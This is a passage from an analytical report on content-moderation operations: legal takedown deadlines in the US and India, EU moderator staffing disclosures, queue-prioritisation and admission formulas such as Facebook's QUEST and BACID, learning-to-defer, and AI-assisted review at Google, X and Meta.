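Several laws now limit how long such a wait can be. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove a non-consensual intimate image and any identical copies they know about. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this limit since 19 May 2026. Platforms face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), so 100 late removals could cost about $5.3 million if each counts as one violation. The law covers services that provide a forum for user-generated content, so it may not cover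 an image generator whose users can't share pictures with one another.

The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance. It suggests giving each request a number and sending status updates to the person who made it. Numbering requests would also let a platform measure its turnaround times, including for requests that nobody has opened.

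A team that closes at weekends can miss a 48-hour deadline even if each review takes one minute and there is no backlog. Reviewers who work from nine to five on weekdays are away for 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. A team that works day and night for five days a week still closes for 48 hours, so a request made just after it closes would reach its deadline as the team returned.

India's limits are far shorter. Under rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, platforms must act on a court order or a reasoned government notice within three hours, down from 36, according to a law firm's summary, Khaitan & Co's *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). They must act on complaints about nudity or morphed sexual images, including deepfakes, within two hours, down from 24. An official statement in August, reported in IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), confirms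 that the three-hour limit is in force, although some newspapers still described the changes as proposals that month. The three-hour limit applies to unlawful content generally, not just the synthetic media the rules are best known for regulating.

The table shows how long the overloaded team above, starting with an empty queue and working around the clock in order of arrival, could meet each deadline:

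| Request | Time allowed | First missed after about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India: complaint about nudity or a morphed sexual image | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| India: court order or government notice | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| India: complaint about other unlawful content | 36 hours | 15 days |
| US: valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours | 20 days |
| India: other user complaints | 7 days | 70 days |

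A platform with a 48-hour limit has nearly three weeks to notice the overload and bring in more reviewers. With a two-hour limit, it has less than a day, which is too little time to train anyone, so it has to keep spare reviewers on every shift or take urgent requests out of the ordinary queue.

### India's deadlines and automatic blocking

India published the amended rules only ten days before they took effect, and few companies can recruit and train a night shift that quickly. The rules also require large platforms to use automated tools to find and block content "exactly identical" to material already removed under government notices. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that, as a result, Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months.

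Meta attributes the increase to automatic detection of identical copies, not to more government orders. But an official of the Congress party's youth wing says in a petition to the Delhi High Court that Meta also blocked birthday greetings and wedding invitations featuring Rahul Gandhi, the Congress politician who leads the opposition in the lower house of parliament. If that is right, the matching catches much more than exact copies. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January.

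Human review of these matches would probably have been practical. The restrictions average about 30,000 a day. At one minute each, checking them all would take 84 reviewers on shift, or about 117 staff before the corrections for leave and spare time. That is a small team for a company of Meta's size, although it would need people who read many Indian languages. The reviewers could release a wedding invitation that the software had wrongly matched, but the rules require the platform to block exact copies even if reviewers think the original order was a mistake.

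Government notices are a much smaller load. Sinha reports that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or nearly 2,000 a day across all platforms. Even at five minutes each, the notices would occupy only about 27 reviewers on an average day. They are difficult to staff because a qualified person must be available within three hours of each notice, including at four in the morning.

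### Rules about the number of reviewers

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, covers public services that generate text, images, audio or video. Since 1 November 2025, it has required providers to have monitoring personnel, whose number "shall be appropriate to the scale of the service". It gives no ratio of staff to users or outputs, so a provider could argue that either ten people or 1,000 was appropriate.

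The standard also gives monitors duties beyond case review, including following national policy and analysing complaints from third parties, and the provider must use their findings to improve the quality and safety of its output. Someone who did only this additional work wouldn't be a human reviewer with authority over individual items. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, doubts how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the intense competition in its AI industry.

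The European Union sets no staffing level either. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen (2025) wrote that the Digital Services Act has no specific rules about the resources platforms must devote to moderation. The Act does require platforms to enforce their own rules diligently, objectively and proportionately.

A required ratio of reviewers to users would be easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" staffing, but it would probably be a poor rule. Two services with the same number of users could need very different teams if one writes computer code and the other makes pictures of people. A limit on turnaround time is closer to what matters to people waiting for a decision. But relying on speed alone is risky, as India's experience shows, because software can meet almost any deadline if nobody checks its decisions.

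### What platforms disclose under EU law

The Digital Services Act does make the largest platforms publish the number of people who moderate EU content. The latest figures cover the first half of 2026. Meta reported about 5,900 moderators, down from about 7,700 in its March report, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's figures show a longer decline:

| Period or date | TikTok's EU moderators |
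| --- | --- |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| End of December 2024 | 5,807 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 |

TikTok had 41% fewer moderators in the latest six-month period than two years earlier, despite a small recent increase. In those six months it removed around 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, Social Media Today reports. That leaves roughly 6 million removals involving people, or about 13 per moderator per working day. But moderators also review videos they leave up, and some cases take far longer than others, so we can't judge from removals how busy the team is or whether it is large enough.

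Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the EU's common format, which cover the second half of 2025. A moderator who speaks three languages may be counted three times in the figures by language. Meta counted all its moderators as proficient in English, though just 4% worked only in English, and some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handled content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators who weren't tied to any language, without explaining what they did. X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. The new format may also explain some of the fall at TikTok, if the company changed how it counted.

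To judge whether a language has enough reviewers, outsiders would need to know how many reviewers there are, how many hours they spend on that language, and how many cases there are. Ten people who each spend an hour a day on Croatian provide fewer hours of review than two who work on it full time.

Turnaround figures are harder to find. In its first report under the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, TikTok said it reviewed 88.7% of content flagged by users within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today. The figure doesn't show how long the other 11.3% took. If most of those reviews took 25 hours, the team is nearly large enough, but if they took three weeks, some queues probably have far too few reviewers. If TikTok also published the time within which 99% of reviews were complete, readers could tell which was the case.

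The EU's public database of moderation decisions doesn't show how long cases wait in a queue. Researchers can only use it to measure the time between a post's creation and the decision on it. Trujillo and colleagues found a median of 372 days for Pinterest, but a picture there may go unnoticed for a year and then get a decision within minutes of being flagged. X reported deciding practically all its cases on the day users created the posts, without any automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

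*Trading nuance for scale?*, another study of the EU data, found that automated moderation is associated with faster enforcement and manual moderation often with longer delays. Waiting for a free reviewer probably explains part of this difference. But platforms also send reviewers the cases that software can't settle, which would take longer even without a queue, so the difference doesn't show how much time more staff would save.

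## Choosing which cases are reviewed first

When cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, the order of the queue determines who stays unprotected while they wait. A woman whose picture is tenth in line has to wait for nine other decisions, and if the queue keeps growing, reviewers may never reach the cases near the bottom.

### Three ways to order the same queue

The simplest rule is first come, first served. It is easy to explain and nobody can jump ahead, but a death threat may wait behind a hundred crude jokes. Putting the most severe cases first avoids that, though it ignores how quickly each case is doing harm and how long it takes to review. Another rule ranks cases by the harm that each minute of review prevents:

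severity × expected further views ÷ review time

Makhijani and colleagues describe a similar measure at Facebook, called review value. It weighs the bad experiences a review would prevent against the cost and effort of reviewing.

Suppose one reviewer has three cases, which arrived in this order:

| Case | Severity | Expected further views | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
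| A: crude insult | 2 | 500 | 1 minute | 1,000 |
| B: threat against a named person | 10 | 300 | 10 minutes | 300 |
| C: fake video of a politician | 5 | 20,000 | 5 minutes | 20,000 |

If the views come evenly over the next 100 minutes and each does harm in proportion to its severity, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | Order | Total harm before the decisions | Decision on the threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
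| First come, first served | A, B, C | 16,340 | After 11 minutes |
| Most severe first | B, C, A | 15,460 | After 10 minutes |
| Most harm prevented per minute | C, A, B | 5,540 | After 16 minutes |

Ranking by harm per minute cuts the total by about two-thirds, but the person under threat waits longest. If a new video like C arrived every five minutes, the reviewer would never reach the threat.

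The formula should count the views a post is still likely to get, because a post that a million people saw last month may have almost no audience left, and removing it now would prevent little. The formula should also account for the chance that an item is acceptable, because nobody knows its severity before the review. If A has a 90% chance of breaking a rule, B 50% and C only 2%, their scores become 900, 150 and 400, so A, the insult, is reviewed first.

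### Facebook's formulas

Makhijani and colleagues use their simulator, QUEST, to test more elaborate formulas. One is for reports that need a very quick decision:

priority = chance of escalation + *α* × time score

A case's priority score is the chance that it will be escalated, as estimated by a classifier, plus the constant *α* times a time score that rises as the case waits. Suppose the time score is the number of hours waited divided by 24. A new case with a 0.9 chance of escalation scores 0.9. A case with a 0.1 chance that has waited 20 hours scores about 0.52 if *α* is 0.5 and 0.93 if *α* is 1, so it goes ahead of the new case only at the higher setting.

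In the simulations, raising *α* made escalated cases wait longer but reduced the number of cases that missed their deadline. An operator choosing *α* therefore has to decide how many late decisions on ordinary cases it will accept to speed up the urgent ones.

The other formula is for posts that are spreading widely:

priority = predicted views × max(1, *w*₁*p*₁, *w*₂*p*₂, *w*₃*p*₃)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the estimated chances that a post concerns civic matters, health or COVID, and each *w* is the weight the operator gives that topic. Suppose every weight is 4. A post with 10,000 predicted views and a 0.9 chance of being about health scores 36,000, so it goes ahead of an ordinary post with 30,000 predicted views. A 0.2 chance gives no boost, because 4 × 0.2 is less than 1.

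Higher weights increased coverage, the share of widely seen posts that someone reviews, for the chosen topics and reduced it for everything else. A weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in topic coverage and reduced overall coverage only modestly. The formula doesn't include severity or the chance of a violation, so reviewers could see a popular, accurate post about vaccines before a less popular false one.

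### Queues that nobody reaches

Facebook's system first chooses a segment, which is a broad group of queues, then a queue within that segment, then a case. If reviewers always work from the highest-ranked queue that has cases, they may never reach the others. Makhijani and colleagues call a queue that reviewers never reach "starved".

Suppose a team can decide 100 cases an hour, and 95 severe and 20 mild cases arrive each hour. Under a strict ranking, reviewers decide all the severe cases and only 5 mild ones, so the mild backlog grows by 15 an hour. If severe arrivals rise to 100, reviewers stop deciding mild cases altogether. The operator could reserve 10% of reviews for mild cases, but with the original arrivals, the severe backlog would then grow by 5 an hour and the mild one by 10. People with severe cases would wait longer so that some mild cases are always decided.

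QUEST compared these approaches on 51 queues in three segments, A, B and C, with most of the valuable cases in A and C. One strategy ranked the segments A, B, C, and the other gave A and C together a 60% share and B 40%. When there were few reviewers, the strict ranking achieved more review value because reviewers spent most of their time on A. With more reviewers, the shares did better because reviewers reached C sooner. This is weak evidence for shares in general, because the strict ranking put a valuable segment last, and ranking the segments A, C, B might have done just as well.

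### Private chats and harm to one person

Any formula that multiplies by expected views gives a private chat a priority of zero, however dangerous the chat is. A user who tells a chatbot how he plans to hurt his wife could harm her even if nobody else sees the conversation.

The same problem affects sexualised pictures of people who aren't famous. Twenty views are trivial for a platform, but if the viewers are a teenager's classmates, they may be nearly everyone she knows. Low expected spread may also be why the Instagram video described earlier ranked too low for human review. The easier reporting that the Oversight Board recommended in that case would help little if the platform then ranked the reports by audience size.

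A more general measure is the extra harm that an hour's delay would cause. For a public post, that depends on how many views it will get in that hour. For a chat, it depends on how likely the user is to act within the hour and what would happen if they did. These harms are hard to compare, because an operator would have to decide how many views of an insult are as bad as a small chance of a killing. It is safer to give private threats and intimate images their own queues, reviewers and deadlines, so that they never compete with viral posts.

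### BACID: deciding what joins the queue

An operator can also shorten waits by letting fewer cases into the queue. Lykouris and Weng, who criticised fixed thresholds for ignoring how busy reviewers are, propose an admission rule called BACID (Balanced Admission for Classification, Idiosyncrasy and Delay). It sorts posts into types and works as follows:

1. Software makes a provisional decision on each new post. It removes the post if posts of that type do more harm than good on average, and otherwise leaves it up.
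2. It estimates the loss from relying on that decision alone. Leaving every post of a type up lets the harmful ones do damage, while removing every post deprives people of the acceptable ones. The software takes the smaller of these two average costs and multiplies it by the time for which a post stays relevant.
3. It multiplies the result by a constant and compares it with the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
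4. If the scaled loss is at least as large as that number, the post joins the queue. If not, the provisional decision stands and nobody reviews the post.
5. When a reviewer is free, the software picks the type with the largest product of posts waiting and review speed. The reviewer gets the oldest post of that type.

The constant is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime of a post. A larger constant would let more posts in and make them wait longer.

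Consider a small forum with at most one new post a minute, four types of post, and a longest lifetime of 100 minutes. The constant is 1/√(4 × 100), or 0.05. Suppose 40% of possible threats are real and do 20 units of harm a minute, while the rest are jokes whose removal costs 5 units a minute. Leaving such posts up then costs 8 units a minute on average and removing them costs 3, so the software removes them. The loss over 100 minutes is 300, which scales to 15. The table adds three other types, also with invented costs:

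| Type of post | Cost per minute if left up | Cost per minute if removed | Lifetime in minutes | Loss without review | Most similar posts that can be waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible threat | 8 | 3 | 100 | 300 | 15 |
| Possible insult | 0.5 | 4.5 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Rumour about a vote that ends in 20 minutes | 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| Probable spam | 4.95 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0 |

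A new threat joins the queue if no more than 15 are waiting. Otherwise, it stays removed without review, and if it was a joke, its author has no protection against the mistaken removal. Spam joins only if no other spam is waiting, because the software is nearly always right about it. The rumours are almost as uncertain as the threats, but they matter for only 20 minutes, so reviewing them after a long wait would be useless.

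Lykouris and Weng prove an upper limit on BACID's average extra loss compared with an idealised scheme that plans with full knowledge of arrivals and staffing and immediately reviews every post it accepts. This limit grows with the square root of the longest post lifetime, so it roughly doubles if posts stay relevant for four times as long. Under a fixed admission rule, the extra loss can quadruple in the worst case. They also show that no rule in a broad class can avoid this square-root growth in every setting. The guarantee covers average loss, so it doesn't set a deadline for deciding any particular post.

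No admission rule can make up for a severe shortage of reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies thresholds that change with congestion and the AI's reliability. It identifies a point beyond which no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly. An operator can also try to reduce the number of cases that need people. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a service that chooses how much effort a chatbot should spend on each task and has a human agent take over the tasks the chatbot can't resolve.

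### How BACID performed

Lykouris and Weng tested BACID in a simulation of 500,000 periods with two types of artificial post. Under the costs they chose, about 16% of one type and 54% of the other were harmful. Staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. On average, the reviewers could review at most about 63% of the posts.

BACID's extra loss stayed close to zero for every post lifetime tested, from 50 to 500 periods. The alternatives were reviewing nothing, reviewing everything, reviewing only one of the two types, and adjusting the mix to arrivals and staffing without looking at the queue. Their losses were much higher and generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. However, BACID was given in advance the average harm of each type and how much that harm varied, which a real platform would not have.

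A platform usually has to learn how harmful each type of content is from its reviewers' decisions, which creates another way for a queue to go unreviewed. In a second simulation, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos were harmful, but the software had no information about either type at the start. A queue of text posts had built up before any videos arrived. A simple learning version of BACID kept choosing the longer text queue, so reviewers never saw a video. Without any decisions on videos to learn from, the software left them all up.

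Lykouris and Weng's solution is a separate queue that holds one post at a time, from a type that the software can't yet classify confidently. The next free reviewer takes that post before any other. In the simulation, this was enough for the software to identify the videos as harmful early on. Lykouris and Weng also report experiments based on datasets of online comments, which are more relevant to an operator than results from artificial posts. In these experiments, their learning algorithm made substantially fewer mistakes than existing moderation practice.

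Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right. This affects the order of cases as well as accuracy, because BACID favours the types of post that are hardest for software to classify, and these may be hard for people too. Suppose reviewers in the forum miss 20% of real threats and wrongly remove 10% of jokes. The average cost after a review is then 1.9 units a minute instead of zero, so a review saves 1.1 units rather than 3. The limit on waiting threats should fall from 15 to 5, which would free reviewers for posts they judge more accurately. An operator that copies the rule should therefore estimate how much a review improves decisions on each type of post.

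The rule also assumes that each post does harm at a constant rate for a known time. Most posts get many of their views early, so a post that has waited an hour may be much less urgent than the rule implies.

### The faked councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short, apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the councillor and one other person reported the video for bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems did not give it enough priority for human review. Both appealed, and again no person reviewed it. The other person then took the case to the Board, which raised it with Meta.

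The video was in an album with a photograph of the councillor and other named women at a protest against the far right. The album and video together received more than 5,000 views. This is a small audience for Facebook, but probably not for a local politician, whose voters may all live in a few neighbouring towns.

How the case entered the queue may have contributed to the delay. According to Makhijani and colleagues, Facebook's queues group cases partly by suspected violation. Both reports were for bullying. Meta's bullying rules protect public figures less than private individuals, and the Board agreed that the video did not break them but ruled that it was hate speech against refugees. A system that ranks a case only under the rule named in the report can therefore give low priority to a post that seriously breaks another rule. Software could check reported posts against all the main rules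 before ranking them.

The councillor's report also drew on her own knowledge that she had never said those words, which the other report could not do. For that reason, a report from the person in a video deserves extra weight if the platform can verify who sent it.

Better prioritisation would have given the councillor a decision, but the video might still have stayed up. When Meta's staff finally considered it, they decided that it broke no rule and didn't need an AI label. The Board overruled them on 17 September 2026, about ten months after the video was posted, but its members were divided. A minority thought that the video attacked the politician's supposed views rather than refugees, and that political speech should be harder to remove.

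The Oversight Board asked Meta to prioritise AI content when users report it, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* (Bell, 2026). The Board also wants heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and more measures to limit the spread of such content. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Board made nine recommendations across this case and another about a young Muslim campaigner. The orders to remove the two videos are binding, and Meta had 60 days to respond to the recommendations.

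Reviewing all reported AI content first would be a crude rule. Suppose users report 100 posts an hour, 40 of them AI-generated, and reviewers can handle 50. If all 40 AI posts go first, reviewers reach only 10 of the other 60, or 17%, instead of the 50% they would reach without the rule. Someone whose former partner shares a real intimate photograph could wait behind a complaint about an AI picture of a cat. A narrower rule would prioritise reports of realistic content that shows an identifiable person doing or saying something damaging. It would have covered the councillor and left reviewers more time for other reports.

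### What happens to an item while it waits

The operator also has to decide what to do with a reported post until someone reviews it. It can leave the post up, hide it or show it to fewer people. The harm and lost value used earlier to set thresholds apply here too, but are counted per view. Leaving the post up causes an average harm of *p* × *m*, where *m* is the harm from each view of a post that breaks a rule. Hiding it loses an average value of (1 − *p*) × *w*, where *w* is the value of each view of an acceptable post.

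If *p* is 0.3 and *w* is 1, the expected harm of hiding a post is 0.7. A reported insult with an *m* of 1 should stay up, because the expected harm of leaving it there is only 0.3. For a reported sexual image of a real person with an *m* of 50, that figure rises to 15, so the image should be hidden at once. BACID works in much the same way, since each post keeps its provisional decision until a reviewer changes it.

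In this simple calculation, the harm from showing a post to half as many people is halfway between the harm from the other two options, so it is never the best choice. Reducing the audience makes more sense for a rumour that spreads through sharing, because fewer early viewers also means fewer people to pass it on. It may also be better where hiding a post does additional harm, such as convincing its author that the platform has already found them guilty. But it does little to protect a woman shown in a sexual deepfake if the remaining viewers are her colleagues.

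A temporary label is another option for faked political speech. A majority of the Oversight Board said that if the councillor's video had not been hate speech, it should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label. Meta could apply such a label while a case awaits review, to warn viewers that the speaker may never have said the words. A label is much less useful for sexual images, which can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are fake.

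An AI service can stop an account from editing photographs of people until a reviewer looks at the case, even though it can't hide a picture the user has already saved. The user can keep using the rest of the service in the meantime.

The risk of leaving a doubtful post up grows with the wait. Ten minutes is a minor risk, but the councillor's video stayed up for about ten months, and by then most of the people who would ever see it had probably seen it. An operator should therefore set a time limit after which it treats an unreviewed post differently. In the Board's 2024 case, Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours and left the image up. For intimate images, it would be better to hide the post when the time runs out and keep the case open.

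Automatically hiding content whenever review is delayed, for every kind of report, would invite abuse. A group that wanted to silence a journalist could report all her articles, add thousands of false reports to slow the queue, and wait for the articles to be hidden. Automatic hiding should therefore require more than a report and a delay, such as a high classifier score or a complaint from someone the platform has verified as the person in the picture.

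## Dividing the work between models and people

To reduce the work that cases take, and not just rank them better, an organisation has to give part of that work to models. It can divide a case between models and people in several ways. Suppose a platform receives a report about an apparently AI-generated picture of a town's mayor accepting an envelope of cash.

### Five ways to divide a case

One way to divide the work is the two-threshold design described earlier, which would send the picture to a person only if its score fell between the thresholds. By early 2025 Meta was using half of this design. Its language models removed items from the review queues when they were highly confident that the items broke no rule, which gave reviewers more time for content more likely to break one. If a model wrongly removed the report on the mayor's picture, the mistake would be hard to notice, because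 the picture would stay up and nobody would open the report.

A platform can instead give a language model the first review. The model reads the picture, the caption and the written rule, then either decides the case or escalates it, for example because the caption may be a joke. People review only escalations and appeals. Their work falls by less than their number of cases does, because the cases they still review are harder. If a model settles 90% of the 108,900 daily flags in the earlier staffing example, and the rest take four minutes each instead of one, the reviewers' daily work falls by 60%, from 1,815 hours to 726.

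Models can also prepare a case for a person to decide. Here a model could search for the original photograph, translate the comments and list other fakes from the same account. This suits bans and police referrals, because a person still makes every decision and the model only shortens the time each case takes. Reviewers may accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough (automation bias), so it is safer to give them the evidence, with links to the originals, without a recommended verdict.

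If 300 accounts post the mayor's picture with small changes, software can group the near-duplicates and apply a person's decision on one of them to the rest. A mistake then affects all 300 posts, so the platform should reopen the whole group when one appeal succeeds. It should also compare captions as well as pixels, because near-identical pictures can need different decisions if, for example, one has the caption "This is a fake".

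Finally, people can write the rules and examples and leave every individual decision to models. Policy staff might write "Remove realistic fakes that show a politician committing a crime, unless the post clearly says they are fake", test the rule on a few hundred labelled posts, and rewrite it if the model gets too many wrong. This needs very few people, but nobody with authority over the mayor's picture looks at it, so the picture gets no human review.

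### Learning to defer

An automated system defers when it passes a decision to a person. Most systems defer when the model is unsure, which assumes that a person would do better on the same case. Learning to defer avoids that assumption by training the system to hand over the cases where the person is more likely than the model to be right.

Suppose a platform has 400 posts to decide, 100 of each type below, and its reviewers have time for 100. The error rates are invented:

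| Type of post | Model's mistakes per 100 | Reviewers' mistakes per 100 | Mistakes a review prevents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badly blurred picture | 45 | 43 | 2 |
| Insult in local slang | 28 | 5 | 23 |
| Satire about a politician | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Link to a fake shop | 2 | 42 | −40 |

A system that defers when it is unsure will send reviewers the blurred pictures, because the model is wrong about nearly half of them. But people can't make out the pictures either. The reviewers' time is much better spent on the slang:

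| Who decides | Reviews | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model decides everything | 0 | 87 |
| People decide everything | 400 | 100 |
| People decide the blurred pictures | 100 | 85 |
| People decide the slang insults | 100 | 64 |

If people reviewed the blurred pictures and the satire as well as the slang, they would do 200 more reviews and prevent only four more mistakes.

To state the rule in general, let *m* be the chance that the model is wrong about an item, *h* the chance that a reviewer is wrong about it, and *c* the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. The system should defer when

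*m* > *h* + *c*

If *c* is 0.05, only the slang qualifies, because 0.28 is more than 0.10. The blurred pictures fall just short, because 0.45 is less than 0.48. When a missed violation is worse than a wrongful block, the same comparison works with expected losses instead of error rates.

Engineers can train one model to judge the posts and another to predict when reviewers will be right. They can also train both parts together, by minimising the average over past cases of

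(1 − *d*) × [model wrong] + *d* × ([reviewer wrong] + *c*)

Here *d* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier give up accuracy on the slang, which people will handle, and improve on the posts it has to decide itself. A tiny change to the model usually leaves this average unchanged, so training can't use it to find which changes reduce mistakes. In practice, engineers minimise a smooth approximation instead.

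The hard part is getting the data. Each training case needs the item, a reviewer's decision and a trusted answer from someone else, such as a panel of experts. If the platform treats its reviewers' decisions as correct, *h* is zero for every item and the system goes back to deferring whatever the model is least sure of. The platform also needs human decisions on some posts that the model would normally settle, or it will never discover that its reviewers are bad at spotting fake shops. With 100 posts of each type, chance can easily throw an estimated error rate off by ten percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to show that people are better than the model at slang, but not that they are better at blurred pictures.

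Reviewers also differ in accuracy. Someone who grew up with the slang may be right 95% of the time, while a colleague from another country may be right no more often than the model. A system that learns a single error rate for all reviewers will send both of them the same posts. It should instead estimate *h* separately for each team and language, and include the wait for the right team in *c*.

### Google's ad review

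In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024), Qiao, Dogra and colleagues describe a system that combines two of these designs. People wrote the instructions, and software copied each decision to near-duplicates. Google wanted to find image ads with sexual content, but running a large language model on every image would have taken too much computing power. The system worked in four steps:

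1. Software picked out images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with earlier violations, or scored highly on smaller models.
2. It dropped duplicates, inactive ads and images that already had a label, and took a varied sample of the rest.
3. A language model answered a question about each remaining image, such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?" Policy experts had tried out several wordings on a small labelled set, and engineers then tuned the best one further.
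4. Software copied the answer to similar images, and used the labelled images to choose the next batch.

This narrowed 400 million images from a 30-day period to about 400,000 for the model to review. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as an older model did, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that broke this policy.

Copying the labels only doubled the number of violations found, so nearly all of the thousandfold saving came from choosing which images to examine. The weakness of this selection is that a new kind of violation from a new account may never reach the language model. Selecting images also made human review feasible. At one minute each, 400,000 images a month would occupy about 37 reviewers on shift each day, although Google would need more for its other policies.

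Google now uses its Gemini models much more widely. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026) reports that in 2025 its systems caught over 99% of violating ads before they ran. Google can only count violations it eventually found, so ads that both the models and the public missed don't lower the figure. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year, and if the 99% refers to those, up to 83 million may have run at least once.

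Google also says it reduced incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80%. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because suspensions and removals fell by 36%, from 39.2 million to 24.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*. If the 80% is a fall in the number of wrong suspensions, the share of suspensions that were wrong still fell by about 69%. Both AI and checks on advertisers' identities contributed to the improvement. Google says its models free its experts for complex work, but doesn't say how many cases those experts decide.

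### X's Community Notes

On X, AI models can propose Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts, but people decide which ones are shown. Volunteers rate each proposed note, and it appears only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own staff run AI systems that propose notes under these rules.

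The largest of these systems is X's own Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how it works. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a note, two language models research and draft, and several others reject weak drafts. The table follows the posts in its largest feed, which takes in posts that even a single user has questioned, over four weeks in June 2026:

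| Stage | Posts |
| --- | --- |
| Entered the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the first model's prediction | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note go to human raters | 8,981 |
| Had a note appear on X | 946 |

Volunteers therefore had to consider notes on only 1.3% of these posts and approved notes on about one in ten of those. Across all feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that appeared, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. The number of notes that appear each day has grown by 86% since X admitted AI writers. The publication Indicator counted the notes independently and found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

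The AI notes have mostly added to what people write. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues take the first figure to mean that volunteers saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be true of many posts, but perhaps nobody would have written a note on the others even without the AI note.

Raters decide which notes appear, but software has a lot of control over which notes they consider. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear, and the Community Writer deletes some of its notes after three or four if another model predicts with high confidence that they will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but a wrong prediction removes a note they might have approved. An approved note isn't necessarily accurate, because approval measures agreement between people with different views. X also trains the Community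 Writer on what raters have approved before.

Independent research suggests that the drafts are good. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes, though the preference was smallest among those on the right. Yet only 13% of the AI notes appeared, against 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap, because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had questioned it. The AI notes therefore usually came later, and they received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only the people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. But they had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content,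 where a writer can rarely look up an authoritative source.

X has also tried having models and people write notes together. Its Grok model drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes from the first three months. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the main claim. Grok often adopted factual corrections but rarely adopted opinions about whether a post needed a note. Even so, these notes appeared less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone.

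The main obstacle was a shortage of participants. The notes drew 211,850 ratings and suggestions, or about 11 per version, barely more than the ten ratings a note needs. Many versions must have received fewer. Each revision also counts as a new note, so volunteers who are asked to improve a draft have less attention for approving another one. Ratings are scarce for ordinary notes too. A Columbia Journalism Review analysis found that well over three-quarters of notes, by people and bots, were still unrated. More AI drafts can't fix this shortage, and without good filtering they would make it worse.

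### Meta's move from reviewers to language models

Meta is giving language models much of the first review on Facebook and Instagram. In December 2025, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would need less human review over "the next few years". On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would introduce the models once they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. The models would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales.

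People would still write the rules, train and test the models, and make the most serious decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that these decisions include whether to report something to the police and the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account. It also says that Meta compares each model with its most experienced reviewers before the model makes real decisions. Meta doesn't promise that a person will decide an appeal about a single post, although in the EU it can't leave that appeal entirely to software.

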